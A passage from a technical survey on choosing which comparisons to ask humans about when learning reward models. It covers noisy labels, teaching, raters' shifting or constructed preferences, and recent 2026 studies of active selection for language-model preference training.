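This dataset has one fixed label for each pair, so a learner that returns to a near-tie would get the same answer every time. It therefore can't test the part of the theory that depends on repetition. The third experiment, a simulation of the round-based design, allows repetition. Its 100 pairs, in 15 dimensions, include 60 with clear margins and 40 near-ties. With 10,048 and with 20,000 labels, a practical version of the algorithm settled the order of more pairs than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it used its labels on the near-ties, which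 all varied in the same direction, and learned little about the other pairs. The larger budget averages 200 labels per pair, which shows that putting near-ties in order takes many labels.

### What knowing the target is still worth

When labels are noisy draws, a teacher who knows the target saves far fewer labels than the teaching dimension suggests. That is an inference from this arithmetic, and none of these papers states it.

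A teacher who knows that k is 4 can ask every question at c = 4, where each answer carries the most information. If the teacher's answers are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, it takes 1,024 of them to estimate k with a standard error of 1/16. An active learner that starts without knowing k needs only a few dozen more. With error-free labels, the teacher would need only two examples.

This assumes that the learner infers nothing from where the teacher places the questions. Otherwise, the teacher could reveal the answer by asking a thousand questions at c = 4, a kind of code that theorists of teaching exclude.

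Zhao and Jun's results suggest the same conclusion for rewards with many weights. Their ideal allocation is the one chosen by a teacher who knows the true weights but can't control the answers. The round-based algorithm starts without knowing the weights, but its main term is proportional to the same ρ*.

A teacher keeps the large saving only if they give labels without error. Someone who knows that k is 4 can work out that the brief response wins at c = 3.95 and the accurate one at c = 4.05, however similar the responses feel. The learner must also treat these labels as certain, which a standard reward model does not do. If a Bradley–Terry model were fitted to those two labels, a k of 3 would come out about four fifths as likely as a k of 4, because the model treats each label as only slightly more likely than not to be right.

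A teacher can also offer a first example of something rare, and noise harms this contribution much less. Raters are far from indifferent about a response that contains plainly dangerous advice, so they will usually label it correctly, and the example still removes the need to search through thousands of random responses.

### When a teacher's example is wrong

For a learner that keeps a version space, the harm from a wrong label depends on where the error occurs. Suppose that k is 4 and the teacher wrongly chooses the brief response at c = 4.05. The learner rules out values of k below 4.05. If it keeps asking questions, later answers move its estimate down towards 4.05, and it settles about 0.05 from the truth. If the teacher instead wrongly chooses the accurate response at c = 1, the learner rules out values of k above 1. Correct answers then move its estimate up towards 1, and it settles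 about three points from the truth.

The learner never queries the region it has ruled out, so no later answer contradicts the wrong label. The only sign of the error is that the later answers all point the same way. Repeating the comparison at the edge would reveal it. The learner can detect a mistake without repeating a comparison only when no hypothesis fits all the labels. A teacher who judges by feel at c = 3.95 and c = 4.05 gets both labels right only 26% of the time. They get both wrong 24% of the time, which leaves the version space empty.

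A wrong seed is worse, because the person-first protocol saves labels by relying on the seed. In the response-length example, suppose the acceptable band runs from 500 to 510 words and the teacher mistakenly accepts a 700-word response. The learner skips its blind search and looks for the ends of the band on either side of 700. Every other length it tries there is unacceptable, so it ends up with a tiny band around 700 and misses the real one.

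The remedy is to lower the probability of hypotheses that conflict with a label without eliminating them. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner that does this converges on the true weights if the comparisons are random, the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with known, positive, finite values of β, and the learner's initial beliefs don't rule out the true weights. In the brevity example with β = 1, a wrong label at c = 1 multiplies the odds of k = 0.5 over k = 4 by about 13. Three correct answers to the same question more than undo this. But a learner that can recover from wrong labels must also give less weight to right ones, so two labels aren't enough for it to finish.

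### Asking easier questions

Zhao and Jun direct labels to near-ties because near-ties are hard to put in order. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) argues that a learner should avoid questions people can't answer confidently. The paper's example is a household robot learning how fast its user would like it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the favourite. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. That question splits the possible speeds in half, but people can't feel the difference between the two options.

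A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second separates ideal speeds below 5 from those above it, as does a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose the user's ideal speed is 3 and the reward falls by one unit for each metre per second away from it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user answers correctly 55% of the time when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, and 98% of the time when choosing between 2 and 8.

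Expected information gain prefers the easier question, because it favours questions that the learner can't predict but the user can answer with confidence.

In the brevity example, the learner can also set two points of brevity against 2c points of accuracy, instead of one against c. The difference in reward doubles, which has the same effect as doubling β, so the number of labels falls from 1,024 to 256. With five points against 5c, it falls to 41. The differences can't grow indefinitely, because scores have limits and two responses that differ that much may be hard to find. People may also make larger errors when they weigh larger differences, which the Bradley–Terry model does not allow for.

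The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Somebody may have to label a given near-tie many times to put it in order, but to learn the weights, the learner can use a pair with larger differences that tests the same trade-off.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users each. Information gain learned faster in all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions. They then tested real people, 15 on two of the simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The groups were small, and the researchers could count wrong answers only in the simulations, because nobody knew the real users'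 true rewards.

The researchers also let simulated users answer "about equal". A parameter δ sets the smallest difference a user can perceive. With δ = 1, a user gives this answer 46% of the time when the rewards are exactly tied and 4% of the time when they differ by four units. The extra option reduced wrong answers in the simulations. In the brevity example, it would reduce the labels needed at the point of indifference from 1,024 to about 890, because "about equal" is evidence that k is close to c.

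A learner can also account for the burden of each question, such as the time it takes to answer. Bıyık and colleagues subtract this burden from the expected information and prove that, under this measure, the learner should stop once even the best question scores below zero.

When a rater is nearly indifferent, three answers to one comparison at c = k carry only as much information about k as single answers to three nearby comparisons, even if the learner uses all three. A developer who keeps only the majority vote loses a quarter of that information. Repetition is more useful for catching slips and for finding out whether raters disagree with themselves or with each other.

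### Choosing who answers

Raters differ in reliability, so a learner can also save labels by choosing whom to ask. When a rater is indifferent between two options, the information in their answer grows with the square of their reliability, β, so it is worth paying four times as much for a rater who is twice as reliable. If the comparisons are random, it is worth paying only about twice as much.

A rater may also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four raters who each judged one kind of situation well and others poorly. The raters compared clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, and a standard algorithm learned a reward from their answers and trained the robot on it. The table gives the robot's average final score over five runs, with the standard deviation.

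| Who answers, and which comparisons | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater, comparisons the reward models disagree on | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert rater, same kind of comparisons | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert rater, comparisons between similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert rater, both criteria combined | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert rater clearly helped with walking. The gain in pole balancing could be chance, because there were only five runs and the spreads were large. Comparisons between similar clips are more likely to fall within one rater's speciality, but they can be uninformative, which may explain the lower pole-balancing score in the third row. The simulation also gave the algorithm each rater's true expertise, which no developer would know for real people.

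A rater who sometimes errs can be more informative than one who never does. Barnett and colleagues point out that a rater who never errs reveals which response is better but not by how much, whereas frequent mistakes indicate a small gap. If the learner already has a good idea of the gap, it is easy to calculate that an answer gives the most information about its size when the rater gets that comparison wrong about 8% of the time. In simulations with 21 raters and three unknown weights, the best strategy was to ask reliable raters first, to find out which responses were better, and less reliable ones later, to find out by how much.

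This finding depends on the learner not choosing the comparisons, which Barnett and colleagues drew at random. In the brevity example, a learner that can choose c freely has no reason to prefer a less reliable rater, because it can vary the question instead of relying on the rater's mistakes. Adding random noise to c gets the same information from a reliable rater.

Freedman and colleagues also account for the cost and timing of questions. At each step, their learner can act on what it has already learned and collect a reward, or give up that reward and pay a rater to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead to decide whether to ask and whom. In a simulated task of recommending academic papers, this worked better than asking questions for a fixed period and then stopping, and choosing a specific rater worked better than leaving that choice open. Their illustration of the task has three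 professors: one answers at random, one almost at random, and one almost perfectly. Choosing the right rater would matter less if the raters had similar skills. The method does not require each rater's β in advance, because it can estimate β from their answers.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Liu, Shi and Sun use D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the rater together. Their model allows each rater's reliability to vary with the kind of conversation. They prove that this joint selection gives a more accurate reward model than choosing only the comparisons, only the raters, or both at random.

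These methods treat differences between raters as differences in reliability. If raters want different things, selecting for reliability can exclude some of them. Suppose most raters have a k of 2, a minority has a k of 6, and the learner has fitted a k close to 2. At c = 4, the minority will contradict the learner's prediction 88% of the time. A learner that measures reliability by agreement with its own model would classify these raters as unreliable and stop querying them. Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters share the same underlying rewards, and leave how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions.

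## Teachers who do not know the target

A person can teach k = 3.1 with two comparisons only if they know the number 3.1. People rarely know their own preferences that precisely, and some have no settled preference. What a protocol can still learn from someone depends on whether they lack precise knowledge of their preference or lack a settled preference altogether.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Many people can judge responses but can't state the rule behind their judgements. In the brevity example, such a person picks the right response at every c without knowing that k is 3.1. They can't write the two comparisons that would teach k, but they can answer bisection's six questions. They can also supply a first example of something rare, such as a dangerous response, if they have come across one, because they don't need to know k to recognise it.

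Other people haven't settled on a k when labelling starts. It may form as they read, or start at 5 and fall to 3 once they notice what brief responses leave out. They will answer every question, but their answers don't all describe the same k. They can supply examples of failures they already care about, but not of failures they haven't noticed.

A teacher may also know their target k exactly but know nothing about the learner, so they can't tell which comparisons it needs or which mistakes it makes. This makes their teaching set worse but doesn't affect their answers, because answering a question requires knowing only the target.

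The worst case is a person who can't judge the items. Suppose the accurate response gives the right dose of a drug and the brief one gives a wrong dose. A person who can't tell the difference will pick the brief response every time. Bisection tests 4, 6, 7, 7.5, 7.75 and 7.875, then places k between 7.875 and 8. The answers are consistent with each other, so the learner can't detect the problem from them. This person may still be able to state a rule, such as "a point of brevity is worth three points of accuracy", which a developer could apply to an expert's accuracy scores.

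| What the person lacks | Can they answer the learner's questions? | Can they supply a first rare example? |
|---|---|---|
| A way to state or produce what they want | Yes | Yes, if they have met one or can find one |
| A settled standard | Yes, but the answers may depend on the order of the questions | Only of failures they already know about |
| Knowledge of the learner | Yes | Yes |
| The ability to judge the items | No | No |

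### Choosing and stating give different answers

Asking people for their k directly would avoid the need for comparisons, but psychologists have found that people asked in this way often contradict their own choices. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of this research.

In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people choosing between options rely on the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, whereas people filling in a number have to weigh one attribute against another.

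In the brevity example, the same effect would make people name a higher k than their choices imply, if they consider accuracy the more important attribute. The gap could be large. If 67% and 4% were the shares of people choosing the accurate response under the Bradley–Terry model, the two values of k would be 3.9 points apart on a line eight points long.

Slovic also describes studies in which people first adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good to them, and in a later session chose between them. People tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split.

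People can even choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize because both are amounts of money. In a later study, replacing the money with prizes such as cinema passes cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%.

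Neither method can be assumed to reveal the true preference better than the other, which is a problem for a protocol that combines them. Suppose a person states a k of 5 but makes choices that fit a k of 3. If they go first and base their examples on the stated number, they will choose the brief response at c = 4.9 and the accurate one at c = 5.1. These labels place k between 4.9 and 5.1, so the learner never asks the questions whose answers would have pointed to 3. The guarantee that a naive teacher can at most double the label count doesn't help, because it assumes correct labels.

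Preference reversals do not always occur. Slovic cites two experiments that eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. He also applies the idea of constructed preferences mainly to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A rater may well have a stable preference between two pancake recipes, but is less likely to have one between two answers about whether to have surgery, where raters seldom get feedback that would help them form one.

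### Standards that form during labelling

Labelling can change what a person is looking for. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution and point out that it makes labels inconsistent. Someone sorting web pages by whether they are about travel may label several pages about luggage before having to decide whether such pages count. Their tool lets people group items and revise the groups as their idea of the category develops. People labelled more consistently with this tool than without it.

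The best evidence for language models comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues' *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. It suggests criteria, writes several checks for each, and keeps the checks that agree best with a person's grades of sample outputs. Nine practitioners used it on a task that involved extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

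Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most be proper nouns. Another participant reconsidered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

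Two participants graded between five and ten outputs before picking any criteria, and both found this useful. But people who graded first still refined their criteria later. One participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues studied nine people, too few to support their general conclusion that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs. The researchers also supplied the task, so most participants had less reason to hold firm views than they would about their own product. Sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. The study does show that experienced people change their standards within an hour, even on a dull task like extracting names from tweets.

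The study also found that five participants distrusted their own grades on some criteria because an automatic check could do better. For example, few people can tell at a glance whether a text is under a word limit, but a line of code can check it. A developer doesn't need a person's label for criteria like that.

### How a changing standard misleads an active learner

Active learning can find k even if the person doesn't know it, but only if k stays constant. Suppose a person's k starts at 5, so they choose the brief response at c = 4 and the accurate one at c = 6. They then notice what brief responses leave out, and their k drops to 3. The learner queries c = 5, 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125, and the person chooses the accurate response each time. The learner's estimate is then that k is between 4 and 4.125, although the person's k was never in that range.

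Random comparisons would probably have exposed the change, because the person would eventually have chosen the accurate response at, say, c = 3.5, which contradicts the earlier choice at c = 4. Bisection never returns to a region it has ruled out. A learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model doesn't rule anything out, but it averages the old standard with the new one, as it would average two raters who disagree.

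The remedy that takes the least labeling is to repeat the first few questions at the end. Here, one more label, for c = 4, would reveal the change, and another six would locate the new k. But this works only if people answer without trying to match their earlier answers. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with their earlier grades. Kulesza and colleagues' tool makes people more consistent partly by reminding them of earlier decisions. The reminders help when a person has forgotten where they drew the line, but they are a drawback if the person would now draw it elsewhere. High consistency therefore doesn't prove that the labels reflect what a person currently wants.

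When people have no standard to begin with, the order of the questions can determine the answer. A rater might be certain to take the brief response when c is below 2 and the accurate one when c is above 6, but have no view in between. The first question in that range forces a decision. Suppose the rater chooses the accurate response, concludes that brevity is worth half a point less than the c shown, and sticks to that from then on. Bisection opens with c = 4, so the rater would end up with k = 3.5, whereas a random first draw of c = 5.5 would have led the same rater to k = 5. In both cases, all later answers would be consistent and would contain no sign of a problem for the learner to detect.

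With bisection, every rater gets the same first question. A hundred such raters would all arrive at 3.5, and their agreement would look like strong evidence of a shared preference. Real people are surely less mechanical, but a developer can check for the effect by giving raters different opening questions. If the learned k depends on the opening question, the protocol has helped create the preference it measured.

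### A person who is still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a milder case, in which the person's rewards are fixed but the person has to discover them by experience. Each round, the person asks a robot for one of several options, and the robot provides either that option or another. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot never sees it and has to infer what the person likes from their requests.

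Suppose a person knows that brief answers please them half the time, but doesn't know that detailed answers would please them 80% of the time. They try one detailed answer. There is a one in five chance that it disappoints them, and if it does, a person who always asks for whatever has worked best so far will never ask for another. A robot that provides what they request will then give them brief answers forever, although their consistent requests result from one unlucky trial. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can get stuck in the same way if it always provides the option that the person has requested most often.

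A robot can avoid this by providing each option at longer and longer intervals, even when the person doesn't ask for it. After two good experiences with detailed answers, the person's average for detailed answers rises from zero to two thirds, and the person starts to ask for them. Chan and colleagues prove that with this strategy the robot's average loss shrinks to zero if the person requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

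A person who is still learning what they like is harder to help than one who already knows. If the person knows the best option and only makes random errors, a robot that chooses the option they request most often makes a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the task lasts. If the person is still learning, the total loss must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

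The researchers trained robots to assist five kinds of simulated person through 50 rounds. Each round had four options, and each option gave a reward of one or zero. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
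| Same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A model of how people behave in such tasks | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning usually did more harm than good. In a separate test, a learner inferred the rewards from the person's first five choices, assuming that the person already knew them. For three of the five kinds of person, its estimate was worse than its starting guess. By analogy, a rater's earliest labels may do more harm than good, which supports the EvalGen participant's call to look at 20 examples first.

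The simulated person who stays after a success and switches after a failure performs poorly alone, because they keep leaving good options after one bad result. With help, they lost only 3.5 points of reward compared with always having the best option. The best unassisted strategy lost 3.2. Their behaviour is easy to help because each request shows whether the last option was good. In general, if the robot picks a wrong option with probability at most f, the person's requests must carry at least

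(1 − f) log₂N − 1

bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 16 options and f = 5%, that comes to 2.8 bits. For preference labels, this suggests asking people how they found the last response rather than what they generally like.

Chan and colleagues did not test real people, and nobody knows which learning strategy real people follow. A robot trained for the wrong strategy often did harm, although the robot trained for the first row of the table also helped the people in the next three rows. The model's central assumption is that people experience the reward. A programmer experiences it by running the suggested code, but a rater who reads two answers about pensions and moves on never finds out which would have served them better. The model also doesn't cover people whose rewards change or who have no fixed rewards to discover.

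### Teaching a learner whose hypotheses are unknown

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, show that teaching may save nothing when the teacher knows the target but not the learner's hypotheses.

In one of their constructions, each item has k features, all positive for acceptable items and all negative for the rest. For example, there might be 2,000 responses, half of them acceptable, with 1,000 features each. The learner uses a threshold on just one feature. If the teacher knows which one, it only needs to label two examples, the acceptable and unacceptable responses closest to zero on that feature. But each feature has a different closest pair. If the teacher leaves out any response, a learner that uses the corresponding feature can misplace its threshold and misjudge that response. A teacher who doesn't know the feature and can't interact with the learner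 must therefore label all 2,000.

Letting the teacher see the learner's predictions solves most of the problem. In the procedure that Dasgupta and colleagues propose, the teacher compares these predictions with the right answers and marks the mistakes. Every item starts with a small weight, and the teacher repeatedly doubles the weights of the misjudged items until those weights add up to at least one. An item becomes a teaching example once its weight passes a random threshold set for it in advance. Items that the learner repeatedly gets wrong are therefore the most likely to become examples. The learner then retrains, and the cycle repeats until no mistakes remain.

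If a teacher who knew the learner would need t examples, this procedure needs on average at most

(1 + t log₂(2m)) × ln(|H|/δ)

examples, where m is the number of items, |H| is the number of hypotheses and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 2,000 items, t = 2, up to 2,001 thresholds and δ = 5%, the bound is 264. That is far more than two, but far fewer than 2,000.

The count covers only the teaching examples. The teacher also checks all 2,000 predictions in each of up to 24 rounds and must know the right answer for each item. A person who did this would have judged every item anyway. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that the procedure suits machines better than people, and they prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the hypotheses must either check or label every item. In their experiments, they use the procedure to shrink training sets that already have labels. On one artificial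 set of 4,000 points, a classifier trained on 19 examples came within one percentage point of the accuracy of one trained on all 4,000.

They also consider a learner that can report whether its remaining hypotheses disagree about an item. The teacher then goes through the items in random order and labels only those on which the hypotheses disagree. This is the "mellow" active learning described earlier, so a teacher who doesn't know the learner can do well by letting the learner ask for labels.

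If the teacher and the learner share a type of model, the teacher can test the learner instead of checking everything. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), Liu, Dai and colleagues study teachers who describe the items with different features from the learner's. Their teacher gives the learner exams to estimate what it has learned, and they prove that the learner reaches the target faster this way than with random examples.

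Showing people the learner's current state doesn't make its behaviour obvious. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 800 people taught a program the borders between coloured regions on a map. They saw the whole map, with the program's current borders drawn over it, but got no explanation of how the program learned. The researchers had tried many learning algorithms beforehand and kept two of the simplest. Even those were difficult at first for people new to machine learning, and more complex ones needed substantially more examples. A reward model's current state can't be drawn on a map, and the model is far more complex than any of these algorithms.

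### Showing contrasting examples

A machine that can choose informative questions for itself can also choose informative examples for a person. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues asked 33 students to find the point on a scale from spiky to smooth where alien eggs switch from hatching snakes to hatching birds. Some students saw eggs at random, some picked their own, and six saw eggs chosen by an algorithm similar to bisection. When the feedback was mostly reliable, students who picked their own eggs located the boundary more accurately than those who saw random ones. When it was very unreliable, the two groups did about equally well. The students who saw the algorithm's eggs seemed to do best, though six is a small group.

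These students had a real boundary to find and saw what hatched from the eggs. The result should apply to people who can observe consequences, such as whether code runs. When the boundary is a matter of taste, people get no such feedback, and a contrasting example can only help them notice distinctions they had overlooked.

Seeing contrasting examples can help people work out what they want. In the EvalGen study, one participant worked out a rule after noticing that some outputs kept the hashtag and others dropped it. A machine could deliberately show such outputs side by side. The contrast can also come from other people's labels. Park and colleagues (2024) built DynamicLabels, a tool that shows developers how crowd workers would label their data before the developers fix the set of categories. In a study with 16 people, the tool revealed conflicts and edge cases that they might otherwise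 have missed.

But an extra example can also change a preference the person already had. Griffin, Liu and Khan (2005) note that adding an option can shift people's choice between the original two, even if the new option is plainly worse than one of them or isn't available. In the brevity example, suppose a learner adds a third response that is as inaccurate as the brief one but a little longer. It loses to the brief response for every positive k, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the original two. If it does, the change will shift the learner's estimate of k. A developer can reduce this risk by showing contrasting examples before labelling starts, then having people judge each pair separately.

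### Interviewing the person

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduces GATE, a framework in which a language model asks a person free-form questions and infers their preferences from the answers. The researchers compared it with active learning, learning from labelled examples, and prompts that people wrote themselves. They report initial evidence that the interviews were sometimes more accurate and took less effort. They also suggest combining free-form questions with the uncertainty measures that active learners use. Their interviewer relied on simple prompting, and their tasks were simpler than the legal and medical decisions they name as future applications.

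The strongest argument for an interview is that one sentence can change the learner's set of hypotheses. In the earlier example of sampling bias, an active learner never queried the person about medical questions, where the person always wanted accuracy. An interviewer could ask, "Are there topics where you would never give up accuracy?" The answer would show that the learner needs more than one k, which no choice of c within its existing set of hypotheses could show.

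Sentences are also ambiguous. All the EvalGen participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the symbol. The language model wrote the same check for both, which only looked for the symbol. The first participant's grades could not correct it because none of the candidate checks captured what that participant meant. One labelled example would have distinguished the two meanings if the learner had been considering both.

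Asking people in an interview how much of one feature they would trade for another reintroduces the gap between what people say they prefer and what they choose. It therefore seems better to use the interview to learn which features and topics matter, and to estimate how much they matter from people's choices.

The interviewer can also suggest ideas that the person didn't already have. When EvalGen suggested criteria, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised to find the ones they wanted. The study can't show whether they recognised criteria they already held or adopted plausible suggestions, because most participants saw the suggestions before they had graded anything. Participants were less pleased with the final checks. Asked on a scale of one to seven whether the checks matched their grades, they gave an average of 3.8.

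Slovic describes a similar dispute about surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. He and two colleagues argued that the designers of such surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view, helping people build a preference is legitimate if the process is careful and open. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that when doctors help patients decide on treatment, they must take part knowingly and without dominating the patient if the conversation shapes what the patient wants.

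A developer training a reward model can measure the influence directly. They can ask a random half of the raters the question about medical topics, ask the other half only what matters to them, and then have both groups choose between the same pairs of medical responses. If the groups choose differently, the wording of the interview has affected the reward model. The difference alone won't show whether the question reminded raters of something they already cared about or made them start caring about it.

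## Active selection of comparisons for language-model reward models

Researchers tested active selection on reward models for robots and games before they tested it on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They chose the pairs on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differed most, a rule they called a crude approximation. In ablation experiments, which each removed one part of the method, they found that the rule made the results worse in some tasks. Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a reading group's notes on the paper, adds that performance was also poor when all the labels came from the start of training.

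Later results on simulated robots were also mixed. The thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* found that the gain over random queries depends on the environment and the task. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), ensemble disagreement beat random queries in every setting tried on one running task, but by less when the learner began with 25 or 100 labels than with 50. The likely reason is that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selection. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs, and that the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more.

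Three studies from 2026 tested active selection on language models, with very different results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) found no consistent gain over random pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* matched or beat other ways of building a dataset while using as little as one-sixth of the labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report (Asghari, Chute and colleagues), needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method with 200,000. All three used a model in place of the human rater.

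| | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | The model in training | 30 other models | The model in training |
| Who answers | Reward models and GPT-5 models | A large language model | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Active rule | Most unpredictable prompts, then widest gap in implicit reward | Five rules, including two that favour wide gaps | Most disagreement within an ensemble |
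| Baseline for the main result | Random pairs with the same online training | Random pairs and other fixed methods | All labels collected before training |
| Measure | Win rate and general benchmarks | Benchmarks for a fine-tuned model and for a reward model | Win rate |

### Random pairs in online training

Oh and colleagues studied online DPO. At each step the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a judge labels some pairs of responses, and the model trains on the labels. DPO gives each response an implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised that response's probability. The active rule keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward to label.

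They tried this on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using data on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and ran each combination of model, data and judge three times. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to that of the same model before preference training. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with GPT-5 models as judges, where they led by between 3 and 19 points. In the three combinations that used the 7-billion-parameter model, active selection had win rates of 49% to 52%, so training achieved almost nothing by that measure.

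Active selection also lengthened each cycle of writing, selecting and training from 9 seconds to 181. Whether that matters depends on the price of a label. If the hardware costs $4 an hour, the extra time adds 19 cents per cycle. Even if a cycle produced only one label, that would be far less than the $1.30 or more that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for one crowdworker sample. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes another selection method, also argues that good human labels typically cost far more than the computation. The extra time is a stronger objection when a machine supplies the labels for a cent or two each.

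Active selection did seem to help where training was fragile. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it barely changed. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs, which is consistent with accuracy collapsing in one run and staying about the same in the other two. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection makes such collapses less likely.

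The evidence for this is weak. Across the 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points six times with random pairs and three times with active selection. If each case reflects a single collapsed run, that is six of 81 runs against three of 81, a difference that could easily be chance. In one of the three active-selection cases, Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions, the model collapsed with active selection but not with random pairs.

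### Fine-tuning and reward accuracy

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a language model scores the two selected responses to each of about 60,000 prompts for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* then uses the finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters using DPO. The results differ between these two uses.

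The table gives the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the fine-tuned model or 0.02 for the reward model.

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
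| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which look for the best response, did worse than random pairs on both measures. They found strong responses but often paired two of them, and the researchers argue that such pairs give a weak training signal. Infomax did worse than random pairs in fine-tuning, and its lead in reward accuracy was not quite statistically significant. Among the methods that need only two responses judged per prompt, only the two rules that favour wide gaps beat random pairs on both measures.

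Those two rules saved far more labels in fine-tuning than in reward modelling. The fine-tuned model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the rules than with 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset, a saving of one third. The smaller saving is the more relevant estimate for anyone who wants an accurate reward model.

A high fine-tuning score can be poor evidence that a method has learned preferences, as the last row of the table shows. That method uses no preference labels from a judge and simply treats a large Qwen model's response as better than a small one's. It had the highest fine-tuning score in the table, but its reward model was much worse than one trained on random pairs.

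The fine-tuning gain is also uneven. About two thirds of DeltaUCB's lead over random pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model grades open-ended answers. The two methods did equally well at following precise instructions. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only with large datasets. The two wide-gap rules still reached their best scores with far fewer labels.

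### Updating online and choosing the question

The tenfold reduction in labels that Asghari and colleagues report comes from two changes together. Their baseline, offline training, collects all the labels on responses from the initial model, then fits a reward model and trains the language model against it. Their best method updates both models after every 64 labels and also chooses which responses to compare.

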